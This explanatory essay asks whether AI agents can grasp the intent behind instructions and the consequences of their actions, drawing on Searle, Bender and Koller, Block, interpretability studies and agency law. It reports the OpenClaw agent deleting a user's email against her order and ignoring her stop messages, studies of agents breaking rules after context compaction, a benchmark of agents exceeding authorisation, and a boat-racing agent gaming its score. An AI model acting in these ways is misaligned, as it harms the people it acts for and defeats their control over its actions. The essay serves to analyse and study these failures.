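# Whether AI systems can understand the intent behind their instructions and the consequences of their actions

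## The question, the systems and the argument

AI agents are computer systems that carry out a task over many steps, choosing each action after observing the result of the last. Most current agents combine a large language model, which generates text by predicting it, with ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions such as sending a message or deleting a file. People who give an agent a task rely on it to work out what they want, which they seldom spell out in full, and to anticipate what its actions will change and how much harm a mistake would do. Computer scientists, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether a system trained to fit data and raise its scores can do this at all, and about whether an agent needs to do it to be safe.

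### The inbox case

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an AI agent, OpenClaw, had started deleting her email without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source program that appeared in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative based on what it knows about the user's life and "its understanding of what you want done". Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

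Willison (2026) copied Yue's posts to his weblog and describes the screenshot that accompanied them. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except mail on a list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there. This account comes entirely from her own posts and screenshots, and it is unclear how much was lost. *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry in the AI Incident Database, reports only an attempt to delete.

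At least four explanations fit. The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent may have still had the instruction but misread it. Some part of the system may have failed to register its importance. Or the agent may have had the instruction, read it correctly, and acted against it.

Yue blamed lost memory. A language model works only from the text it receives at each step, and the maximum length of that text is called the context window. An agent's context holds the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, so a large inbox fills it quickly. When the context gets too long, the software around the model replaces the full record with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out. Yue's small test inbox had caused no trouble,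 but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that her instruction was lost in the process.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. Their agent could list, read and delete mail, and had an order not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a scripted message that told it to continue but authorised no deletion. It then deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the order. This supports Yue's account, but loss of the order cannot be the whole explanation. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the order, and it still deleted mail in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the order in the first message after compaction.

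Lost memory is also hard to separate from missed importance, because a language model usually writes the summary and has to choose what to keep. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models requests that a standing rule forbade, such as emailing someone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in full view, but after compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. The acting model was the same, so the difference came from what the summarising model chose to keep. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions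 of what to build. The summariser's own instructions may be partly to blame, since they tend to focus on continuity of the task. When Wang and colleagues used instructions that also covered standing constraints, more constraints survived, though still fewer than 40 per cent in long chat histories.

There is less evidence that the agent misread the instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue was having the agent archive old mail from other accounts when she told it to check "this inbox too". The word "too" could mean that it should archive old mail in the new inbox as well, but the rest of her sentence rules that out, and the routine had worked on the test inbox for weeks. However, a summary can introduce a misreading later. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary turned the request for suggestions into the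 task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

The agent's own words are weak evidence for the remaining explanation, that it knew the order at the time of the deletion and did not follow it. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the order, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). Her question had just put the order back into its context, and a confession was a likely reply whatever had happened earlier. The 13 sessions in which Wang and colleagues' agent deleted mail right after a reminder are better evidence that an agent can have an order in its context and act against it, though the altered summary may have counteracted the reminder.

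OpenClaw aborts a run when a message matches a phrase on a fixed list. PC Gamer noticed that Yue never sent "stop" on its own, which would reportedly have worked. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in a version numbered with the following day's date, and its help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now includes all three phrases she used to try to stop the run. Matching a phrase against a list takes no understanding, and a longer list might have saved her mail. The screenshot does not show whether the model received her messages during the run.

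### How current agents are made

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast stock of text, which they cut into words and pieces of words, or tokens. At each point in the text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers so as to shrink the total

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

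where xₜ is the token that in fact came next. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, it incurs a penalty of 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The score measures prediction and nothing else. Predicting well may still call on a good deal: anyone guessing the next line of a complaint to a waiter does better with some idea of what the customer had wanted. How much of such an idea a network acquires is one of the matters in dispute.

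A network at this stage continues text, which does not yet make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further on human judgements. People write answers for it to imitate, and they compare pairs of its own answers and mark the better one. From the comparisons developers fit a second model, which gives each answer a number r such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

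1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-reward outputs more likely, then pushes the first model towards answers with a high r. This stage is much of the reason a model follows an instruction like Yue's, because raters prefer answers that follow instructions. But raters mostly judge the written answer and seldom see what would have resulted from acting on it.

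Further reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can score, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Nobody prescribes how the model should solve the task. It may try many routes over many steps, and training makes the routes that scored well more likely. If the scoring program does not check for some kind of damage, such as the loss of an unrelated file, that damage does not affect the score.

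The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and keeps the cycle going. When the model writes a line requesting the deletion of a message, the harness deletes the message and adds the outcome to the context. In most agents the model's adjustable numbers stay fixed during this process, so what training has built into the model is present at every step. Yue's order, however, existed only in the conversation, where a summary could drop it. Chen's figures reflect this difference. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for prohibitions such as the one on disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often respect without any rule in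 the context.

### Principals, autonomy and safety-critical functions

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. An AI agent's principal is likewise the person or organisation it acts for, which in the inbox case is Yue. A principal may welcome actions that she has not authorised. Yue might have been glad to lose much of that mail, but she had not authorised the agent to remove any of it.

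In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler treats machine autonomy as a machine's control over its own activity, which is a matter of degree. He takes from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, three respects in which a system can be more or less autonomous: how far its past experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than coming from a designer, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. Self-driving cars are autonomous in a milder sense that requires no life-plan, since people give them significant control within their domain.

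The milder sense is the one that matters for agents like Yue's. It lets a person hand over one function and keep another, as Yue tried to do when she gave the agent the sorting but kept the decision to delete. It also fits the computer scientist John Thickstun's description of these agents. He told Anadolu that their defining feature is that they keep working while the user showers or sleeps.

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause grave damage, as with braking a car or setting a drug dose. Sorting email normally is not safety-critical, and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, acknowledges that Yue's inbox may matter greatly only to her. But whether a function is safety-critical depends on the setting as well as the software. The same agent would have a safety-critical job if it sorted the inbox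 where a hospital receives test results from a laboratory. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, spoke about the case at a trade fair in Barcelona and asked more generally how people can make sure that they can delegate to such systems "in a trusted way".

### The sceptical argument

One answer to Crawford is that for a large class of tasks they cannot. The reasoning goes as follows.

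1. In open settings an autonomous system meets cases that nobody foresaw.
2. To act safely in such cases it must judge the consequences of its actions, the principal's intent and the stakes.
3. Such judgement requires understanding.
4. Statistical learning and optimisation cannot produce understanding.

Therefore systems made in this way cannot act safely alone in open settings.

The parts of the argument predate today's AI agents. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus held that people cope with new situations through a sense of what is relevant that no set of rules captures. His main targets then were programs made of explicit rules. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers. If he is right, no method of programming a computer, including statistical learning, is enough to give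 it understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more narrowly in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Brian Cantwell Smith comes closest to the whole argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, at which machines excel, from judgement, which he ties to a commitment to the world that the calculations are about, and he warns against giving reckoning systems work that requires judgement.

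Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and rejecting any of them raises difficulties. The premise that open settings bring unforeseen cases is hard to deny outright. The unforeseen difference can be as ordinary as size, which is how Yue says her real inbox differed from her test inbox. One can deny the premise for a particular system by claiming that its designers can list the conditions it will meet and keep it within them, as they can with a lift. But that makes the setting closed, so the sceptic's claim about open settings is unaffected.

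The claim that safety requires the agent to have judgement is easier to doubt. If the harness had blocked every deletion until Yue clicked to approve it, her mail would have survived however the model interpreted her order. But anyone who relies on such limits has to assume that people can set them in advance, strictly enough to prevent grave harm in cases they did not foresee and loosely enough to keep the agent useful. Requiring approval for every step may make an agent safe, but it leaves the agent little autonomy.

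Another reply is that judgement is necessary but does not require understanding. Chess programs find strong moves, yet few people think they understand what a game is for. On this view the evidence must come from performance, and its defenders need a reason to expect that success in tested cases will carry over to untested ones. They must also account for present performance, since agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs on a benchmark that SmarterArticles describes. The argument is valid only if "understanding" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means reliable competence, the claim that judgement needs understanding is close to a truism, and experiments can test the claim about statistical learning. If it means conscious experience, the claim about statistical learning looks stronger, but the claim that judgement needs understanding looks much weaker.

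That leaves the claim that statistical learning and optimisation cannot produce understanding. Those who deny it hold that some combination of prediction, human ratings and scored tasks can teach a system what actions bring about and what people mean. They commonly argue that natural selection also only favoured what worked, and it produced creatures that understand. This shows at most that some process of optimisation can produce understanding, given bodies, a world to act in and a very long time. It does not show that training on text and scored tasks can. Those who think it can must also explain failures like the one in Yue's inbox. The security specialist Bruce Schneier gave Anadolu the start of an explanation when he said of agents that misconstrue a context, "They are using the understanding they have." On that view, understanding comes in degrees and present agents have too little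 of it. A sceptic will reply that they have none and that their successes have some other source. The incident does not settle which view is right, since a human assistant working from a colleague's careless summary could have deleted the same mail.

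## What it would mean for a machine to understand

The sceptical argument depends on whether statistical learning can produce understanding, a word people use for at least four things. A person who understands an instruction usually has all four, so we seldom need to separate them, but a machine might have only some.

### Four senses of the word

A grasp of meaning is knowing what words refer to. A child who can point to the boiler, the fuse box and the stopcock when asked has it, but may not know that closing the stopcock cuts off the boiler's water. A child who doesn't know this lacks causal grasp, which is knowing how things depend on one another and how changing one would affect the others.

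It is also possible to understand cause and effect without understanding meaning. An engineer given a wiring diagram with labels in a script she cannot read can still work out that opening a certain switch will stop a certain motor, but she will not know whether the motor drives a desk fan or a hospital ventilator.

Reliable competence is getting things right even when circumstances change. A ship's autopilot holds its course through winds and currents it has never encountered, although it does not understand any words.

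Finally, there is the conscious experience of meaning, the difference between hearing a sentence in one's own language and hearing noise. A dreamer can feel strongly that a proof makes sense without grasping how its steps depend on each other, then wake to find that it was gibberish.

Writers on AI often use "understanding" in only one of these senses. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use it for the grasp of meaning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, which is closer to causal grasp. Others link understanding to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects this link can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

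### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he did not, though the story never says so. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story. Searle (1980) called this view strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

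Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to choose which characters to hand out in response to others, identifying them by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside are handing in stories and questions, and they take what he hands out as answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows.

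1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines that do. But he claimed that a program works only on the shapes of symbols, and that shapes alone do not give the symbols meaning. He applied this even to a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He argued that a man could run such a program by opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

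The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. He added that if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

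Memorising the rules does not settle the matter, though. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. The philosopher David Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind, created by the running program, with its own beliefs and memories. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence of whether the questions were understood. A defender of strong AI can accept the second premise and restate the first as the claim that running the program creates understanding somewhere. Searle objects, with some force, that such replies beg the question, because the only reason to believe in the second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

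Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of how its use is linked to that thing. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside would not know where they came from. On a causal theory, the link gives a word its reference whether or not he knows about it. A robot that fetches a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese grasps meaning in the practical sense. If it still lacks something, that seems more like conscious experience, and by 2010 Searle described his conclusion as being about consciousness as well as meaning.

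Searle also stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a program to make mistakes that a person who understood would avoid.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller's argument does predict mistakes. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the language.

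1. Meaning relates language to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only the form of language, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to identify the relation.

Therefore a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place. It manages small talk well. When the other castaway sends instructions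 for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can only send a vague compliment similar to ones that were well received before. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to say.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for help with the bear, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Few people who have used a current assistant would expect that answer from it. The octopus did badly partly because it had overheard only two castaways, who may never have mentioned bears, whereas the web is full of advice about them. Bender and Koller maintained that the amount of text makes no difference. They may be right about meaning, since a system could repeat sound advice about bears without being able to recognize one, but their claim has been less accurate as a prediction of which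 questions models would fail to answer.

Bender and Koller came close to separating the claim that a text-trained model does not grasp meaning from the prediction that it will fail. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on text in two languages without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller accepted that high accuracy from such a system would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation might not require a grasp of meaning. Anyone who says the same about each new task that a text-trained model masters can keep denying that it grasps meaning, but can no longer use that denial to predict that it will fail.

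The main reply to the octopus argument is that contact with the world supplies what text leaves out, and Bender and Koller largely agree. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from computer code with tests that specify the correct output for each input. Current agents have contact of this kind. People rate their answers, programs score their work, and the harness returns the result of each action. Bender and Koller also accept that communicative intents can be about computer file systems. So when an agent sends a command to delete a file and then receives a listing without that file, "delete" is connected to something beyond the text, and the second premise is false of that agent. But this contact teaches the agent much more about what deletion does to a mailbox than about what the lost mail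 was worth to its owner, which the agent mostly has to learn from text.

### The lookup table

Bender and Koller add that an octopus that kept up the deception without learning meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block had imagined a finite machine of this sort. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. Block suggested that the programmers might write every reply as his Aunt Bertha would give it.

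1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything that anyone types.
2. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

Therefore the ability to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses.

He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play comes entirely from the grandmasters.

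The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation consists of 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this does not matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

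This works as an answer about definitions, but for machines that exist, the size of the table matters. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers cannot store replies to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If it handles most of them well, it must be working replies out from parts that many conversations share. Researchers can sometimes see a network change from memorising to working answers out during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe an effect called grokking, in which a network appears only to memorise its examples for a long time, then quite suddenly starts to get new cases right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time.

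Compactness shows that a network has found some shared structure, but not that the structure is the right one. Block points out that his machine could be much smaller if it combined a few stored conversations with tricks like those of a 1966 program that posed as a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Larger networks use tricks too. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on words that happened to go with the right answers. When researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, its score fell to chance. Good tricks and real structure can produce the same answers on familiar cases, which is a reason to examine how a network works internally.

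### What researchers have found inside models

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Whether a move is legal depends on where all the discs are. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from games until it could continue them with legal moves. The training data included no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, which it did with high accuracy. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, the model's choice of moves could change to suit that board. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

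A powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves instead of reading it from the model, and simple linear probes had done poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the model recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With this coding, a linear probe could read the board, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting fixed patterns of activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and found that all of them formed similar representations of the board.

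The Othello work seemed to show that a network can learn how its small world works by predicting sequences, but a later study of taxi routes seemed to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The best network, trained on rides that wandered at random, proposed legal turns 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then drew the map implied by its routes, adding a nonexistent street only when they could not fit a route to the real ones. The resulting map was a tangle, with streets running in physically impossible directions. The network also did much worse when they forced it into detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the street map.

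Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, opened up the same network and found an accurate map inside. At each of its 48 layers, the network's state is a list of 1,600 numbers. For every intersection v, they averaged this state over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average for all intersections, which left a pattern uᵥ characteristic of v. These patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To find out whether the network used them, the researchers waited until the taxi was at an intersection X, one move from its goal, and changed the state h to

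h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where T is another intersection one move from the goal, but in a different direction. If the network relies on these patterns, it should now choose the move that would be right from T. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 trials, against 8 per cent when they used the patterns of random intersections and none when they changed nothing. The streets were there too. When the researchers put in the pattern for one intersection and then a move, the pattern that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

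They also found a pattern that records the direction of the destination, which they called a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant goals. When they held it at north or south, the taxi went in that direction.

The network's routes implied such a bad map because it represents all 4,516 intersections in a small part of its state, where their patterns overlap. The pattern for the taxi's true position is usually the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such moments made up 0.1 per cent of training and 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the map. When the correct pattern weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Most of these errors do no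 harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns. When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on the forced detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

To test whether their network had the right map and merely made occasional errors, Vafa and colleagues added artificial errors to correct routes. These did not produce the same tangle, but errors that cluster late in long rides may have different effects from artificial ones. The experiments inside the network are stronger evidence that it had the right map, because they changed the record of position directly and the route changed with it. But this evidence applies only to the network trained on random rides. In networks trained on shortest routes, or on slightly disturbed versions of them, Beckmann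 and colleagues could identify at most 17 per cent of intersections to the same standard, and these networks almost never completed the detours. A network trained only on efficient routes apparently does not need most of the map. The criticism of having learned no coherent map still applies to these networks.

The taxi network is the clearest case so far of a system that grasps cause and effect but doesn't perform reliably. It contains an accurate record of which turn leads where, yet it still gets lost on long rides. Its world is also very simple, because the places are fixed and each move always has the same result.

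Evidence about large language models is patchier. Beckmann and Queloz arrange it in three tiers. At the lowest tier, a model has a single internal pattern, or feature, that unites the many ways one thing can appear. At the second, it connects features into facts and tracks how those facts change. At the highest, it has a compact rule from which many facts follow. Their main example of the lowest tier is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active in response to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. The feature reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

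The feature links words to pictures and affects what the model writes, which goes some way towards a grasp of meaning. But a sceptic can reasonably object that anything that compresses text well will have internal states that correlate with what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a state counts as representing the bridge if the model uses it to succeed at tasks about the bridge, and that training gives the state this function by keeping what works. The steering experiment only partly supports their answer. It set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside normal operation, so it is better evidence that the feature can control the output than of what the feature does in normal use.

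Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the higher tiers do not replace the lower ones. A model that has a general rule may still use memorised fragments and rough shortcuts. A user who gets a correct answer usually cannot tell which of these produced it, and a shortcut is more likely than the rule to fail on an unusual case.

### Which senses matter for safety

Reliable competence is closest to safety itself, because people mainly want a safe agent to keep avoiding serious harm when conditions change. Block's machine shows that competence could in principle exist on its own. If its programmers had listed a safe response to every possible situation, the machine would be safe without grasping anything. But nobody can write that list. Any list people can write will omit the situations nobody foresaw, and an agent in an open setting has to work out what to do in those.

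A grasp of cause and effect matters because it is the most plausible way for an AI system to anticipate the consequences of its actions. It also gives people a reason to expect that success in tests will carry over to untested situations. But the taxi network shows the risk of relying on it too heavily, since an accurate map did not keep the taxi on real streets. Evidence has to show that the agent uses its grasp of cause and effect, and under which conditions it stops doing so.

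Grasping meaning matters just as directly, at least in the practical sense of connecting words with the right things. An agent that knows exactly what deletion does will still cause harm if it misidentifies the folder that "the old project" refers to. Whether the agent also has the further kind of understanding that Searle thought programs lack doesn't affect which folder it deletes.

It is hard to see how a system that had meaning, causal grasp and reliable competence, but no conscious experience, would act differently from one that had all four. It would still identify the right inbox, foresee the loss of the mail, and continue to do both in unfamiliar conditions. If it did worse than a conscious system at any of this, it would be falling short in one of the three things it was assumed to have.

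Conscious experience can help people, because feeling confused prompts them to stop and ask. A system without feelings would need another signal that it didn't understand, but if that signal came on in the same cases, the system would stop and ask in the same cases. The feeling is also not very reliable. A person can dream of having a proof and wake to find that it makes no sense. The worry that only a being that can suffer will take harm seriously is about whether anything matters to a machine. That is separate from understanding, since two people can understand a situation equally well and still care about it differently.

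A more serious objection is that the other three may be impossible without experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle, holds that the core of the problem is conscious feeling, and that feeling requires sensory connections to the world. If something like this is true, machines without experience will keep failing to connect words with things, to foresee effects or to cope with change. Tests of those abilities would reveal the failures, which would be just as dangerous in a conscious machine.

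## What a principal's intent is and whether it can be learned

An agent may know which folder "the project folder" refers to and exactly what deletion does, and still not know what its principal wants. Suppose Dana, an architect designing a house extension, tells her agent, "Clean up the project folder." The folder holds forty old versions of the drawings, a spreadsheet of fees, some notes by her colleague Tom, and several hundred photographs of the site. What the agent should do depends on whether it goes by her words, what she meant by them, her reason for saying them, what she would want if she knew more, what is good for her, or what she has permitted.

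### From the words to the purpose

An agent that deleted everything in the folder would have satisfied the literal instruction to clean it, because an empty folder is clean. Trained systems do find solutions of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

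A human assistant would know that Dana didn't want an empty folder. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained why in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes saying as much as they need and staying relevant. If the literal words fall short of that, listeners infer what else the speaker must have meant. Grice called this inferred meaning an implicature. If Dana had wanted everything gone, "delete the project folder" would have been the obvious thing to say. She said "clean up", and she is still working on the house, so she must mean that the agent should remove clutter and leave her work alone. But speakers can cancel an implicature. Dana could add "in fact, get rid of all of it" without contradicting herself, so an agent that knows what a phrase usually means still has to notice when that meaning doesn't apply.

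A listener has to use the same reasoning to work out how far an instruction extends. In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, Summers Stay (2018) imagines a boy who hits a baseball through a window and whose mother says "don't do that again". She could mean that he should never hit a ball with a bat, never play near the house or never move his arms. The boy works out that he shouldn't send things flying where they might break someone's property, and that this also rules out throwing a stick indoors near a lamp. Summers Stay thinks he can work this out because he has a lifetime of experience and wants roughly the same things as his mother. No speaker could spell out all the limits of a command, so the listener has to supply most of them.

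A system can correctly understand what Dana meant without knowing why she wants it. If she is about to share the folder with her client, the system should remove the fee spreadsheet, though nobody would call it clutter, and it only needs to move the old drawings elsewhere. If she is short of disk space, moving the drawings to another folder on the same disk won't free any.

In United States Army doctrine, a commander's intent states the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. It allows subordinates to act usefully when the plan no longer works and they can't reach the commander. An officer ordered to hold a bridge so that supplies can cross will look for another crossing if the enemy destroys the bridge, while an officer told only to hold it would have no reason to. The order's other limits still apply. If the commander has forbidden the use of a neighbouring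 village, the officer can't route the supplies through it, even if doing so would serve the purpose.

### Preferences, interests and permission

Dana's purpose may rest on a mistake, for example if she is content to lose the photographs because she wrongly believes that Tom has copies. Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could be designed to follow, and only two of them, instructions and expressed intentions, are about what the principal said and meant. The others are revealed preferences, or what her behaviour shows she prefers; informed preferences, or what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts; her interests, or what is objectively best for her; and values, or what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

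Behaviour is weak evidence of what a person wants in situations they have rarely faced, which Gabriel notes include emergencies. Dana has not opened the photographs for a year, so her revealed preference might be to lose them, even though she might need them if a neighbour sued her over a cracked wall. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values, though companies often use clicks as evidence of what users want.

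Following Dana's informed preferences would save the photographs, because she would want them if she knew that Tom had no copies. But nobody can observe these preferences. The agent has to estimate what Dana would want if she knew more than she does, and the more it corrects her actual wishes, the more room it has to replace them with its own guesses. Fully informed wishes can also be harmful. Dana might want the photographs gone because they show that her builder cracked the wall.

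Her interests can differ from even her informed preferences. Keeping complete records for ten years may be best for her even if she knows all the risks and would still rather have a tidy folder. An agent that kept the records against her wishes would be acting as her guardian. Gabriel's own objection is that something can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to it, and his example is stealing. He favours principles that let the principal direct the agent within limits that protect other people. He argues that the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

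His list does not include permission as a separate item, although permission can differ from everything on it. Dana might be delighted that the old drawings are gone without having authorised the agent to delete them, just as Yue had not authorised the deletion of mail she may have been glad to lose. The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law Third, Agency (2006) sets out how authority relates to a principal's aims in American law. An agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when it acts. Dana's agent may therefore create an archive folder she never mentioned, but whether it may permanently delete anything depends on what a reasonable person in its position would take "clean up" to allow. A lucky guess about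 her wishes would not give the agent authority, which has to come from something she conveyed.

The law developed this standard for human agents, but people can apply it to a machine's actions without deciding whether the machine understands anything. They can ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have thought that Dana allowed the deletion. They can also ask whether Dana had the right to allow it, which she may not have had for Tom's notes.

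In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark on which agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and turned them into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, criteria for success and a list of actions the principal had not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. The test software did not block these actions, but every task could succeed without them. Four models attempted every task with three harnesses and two levels of reasoning, and they overstepped in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, depending on the combination.

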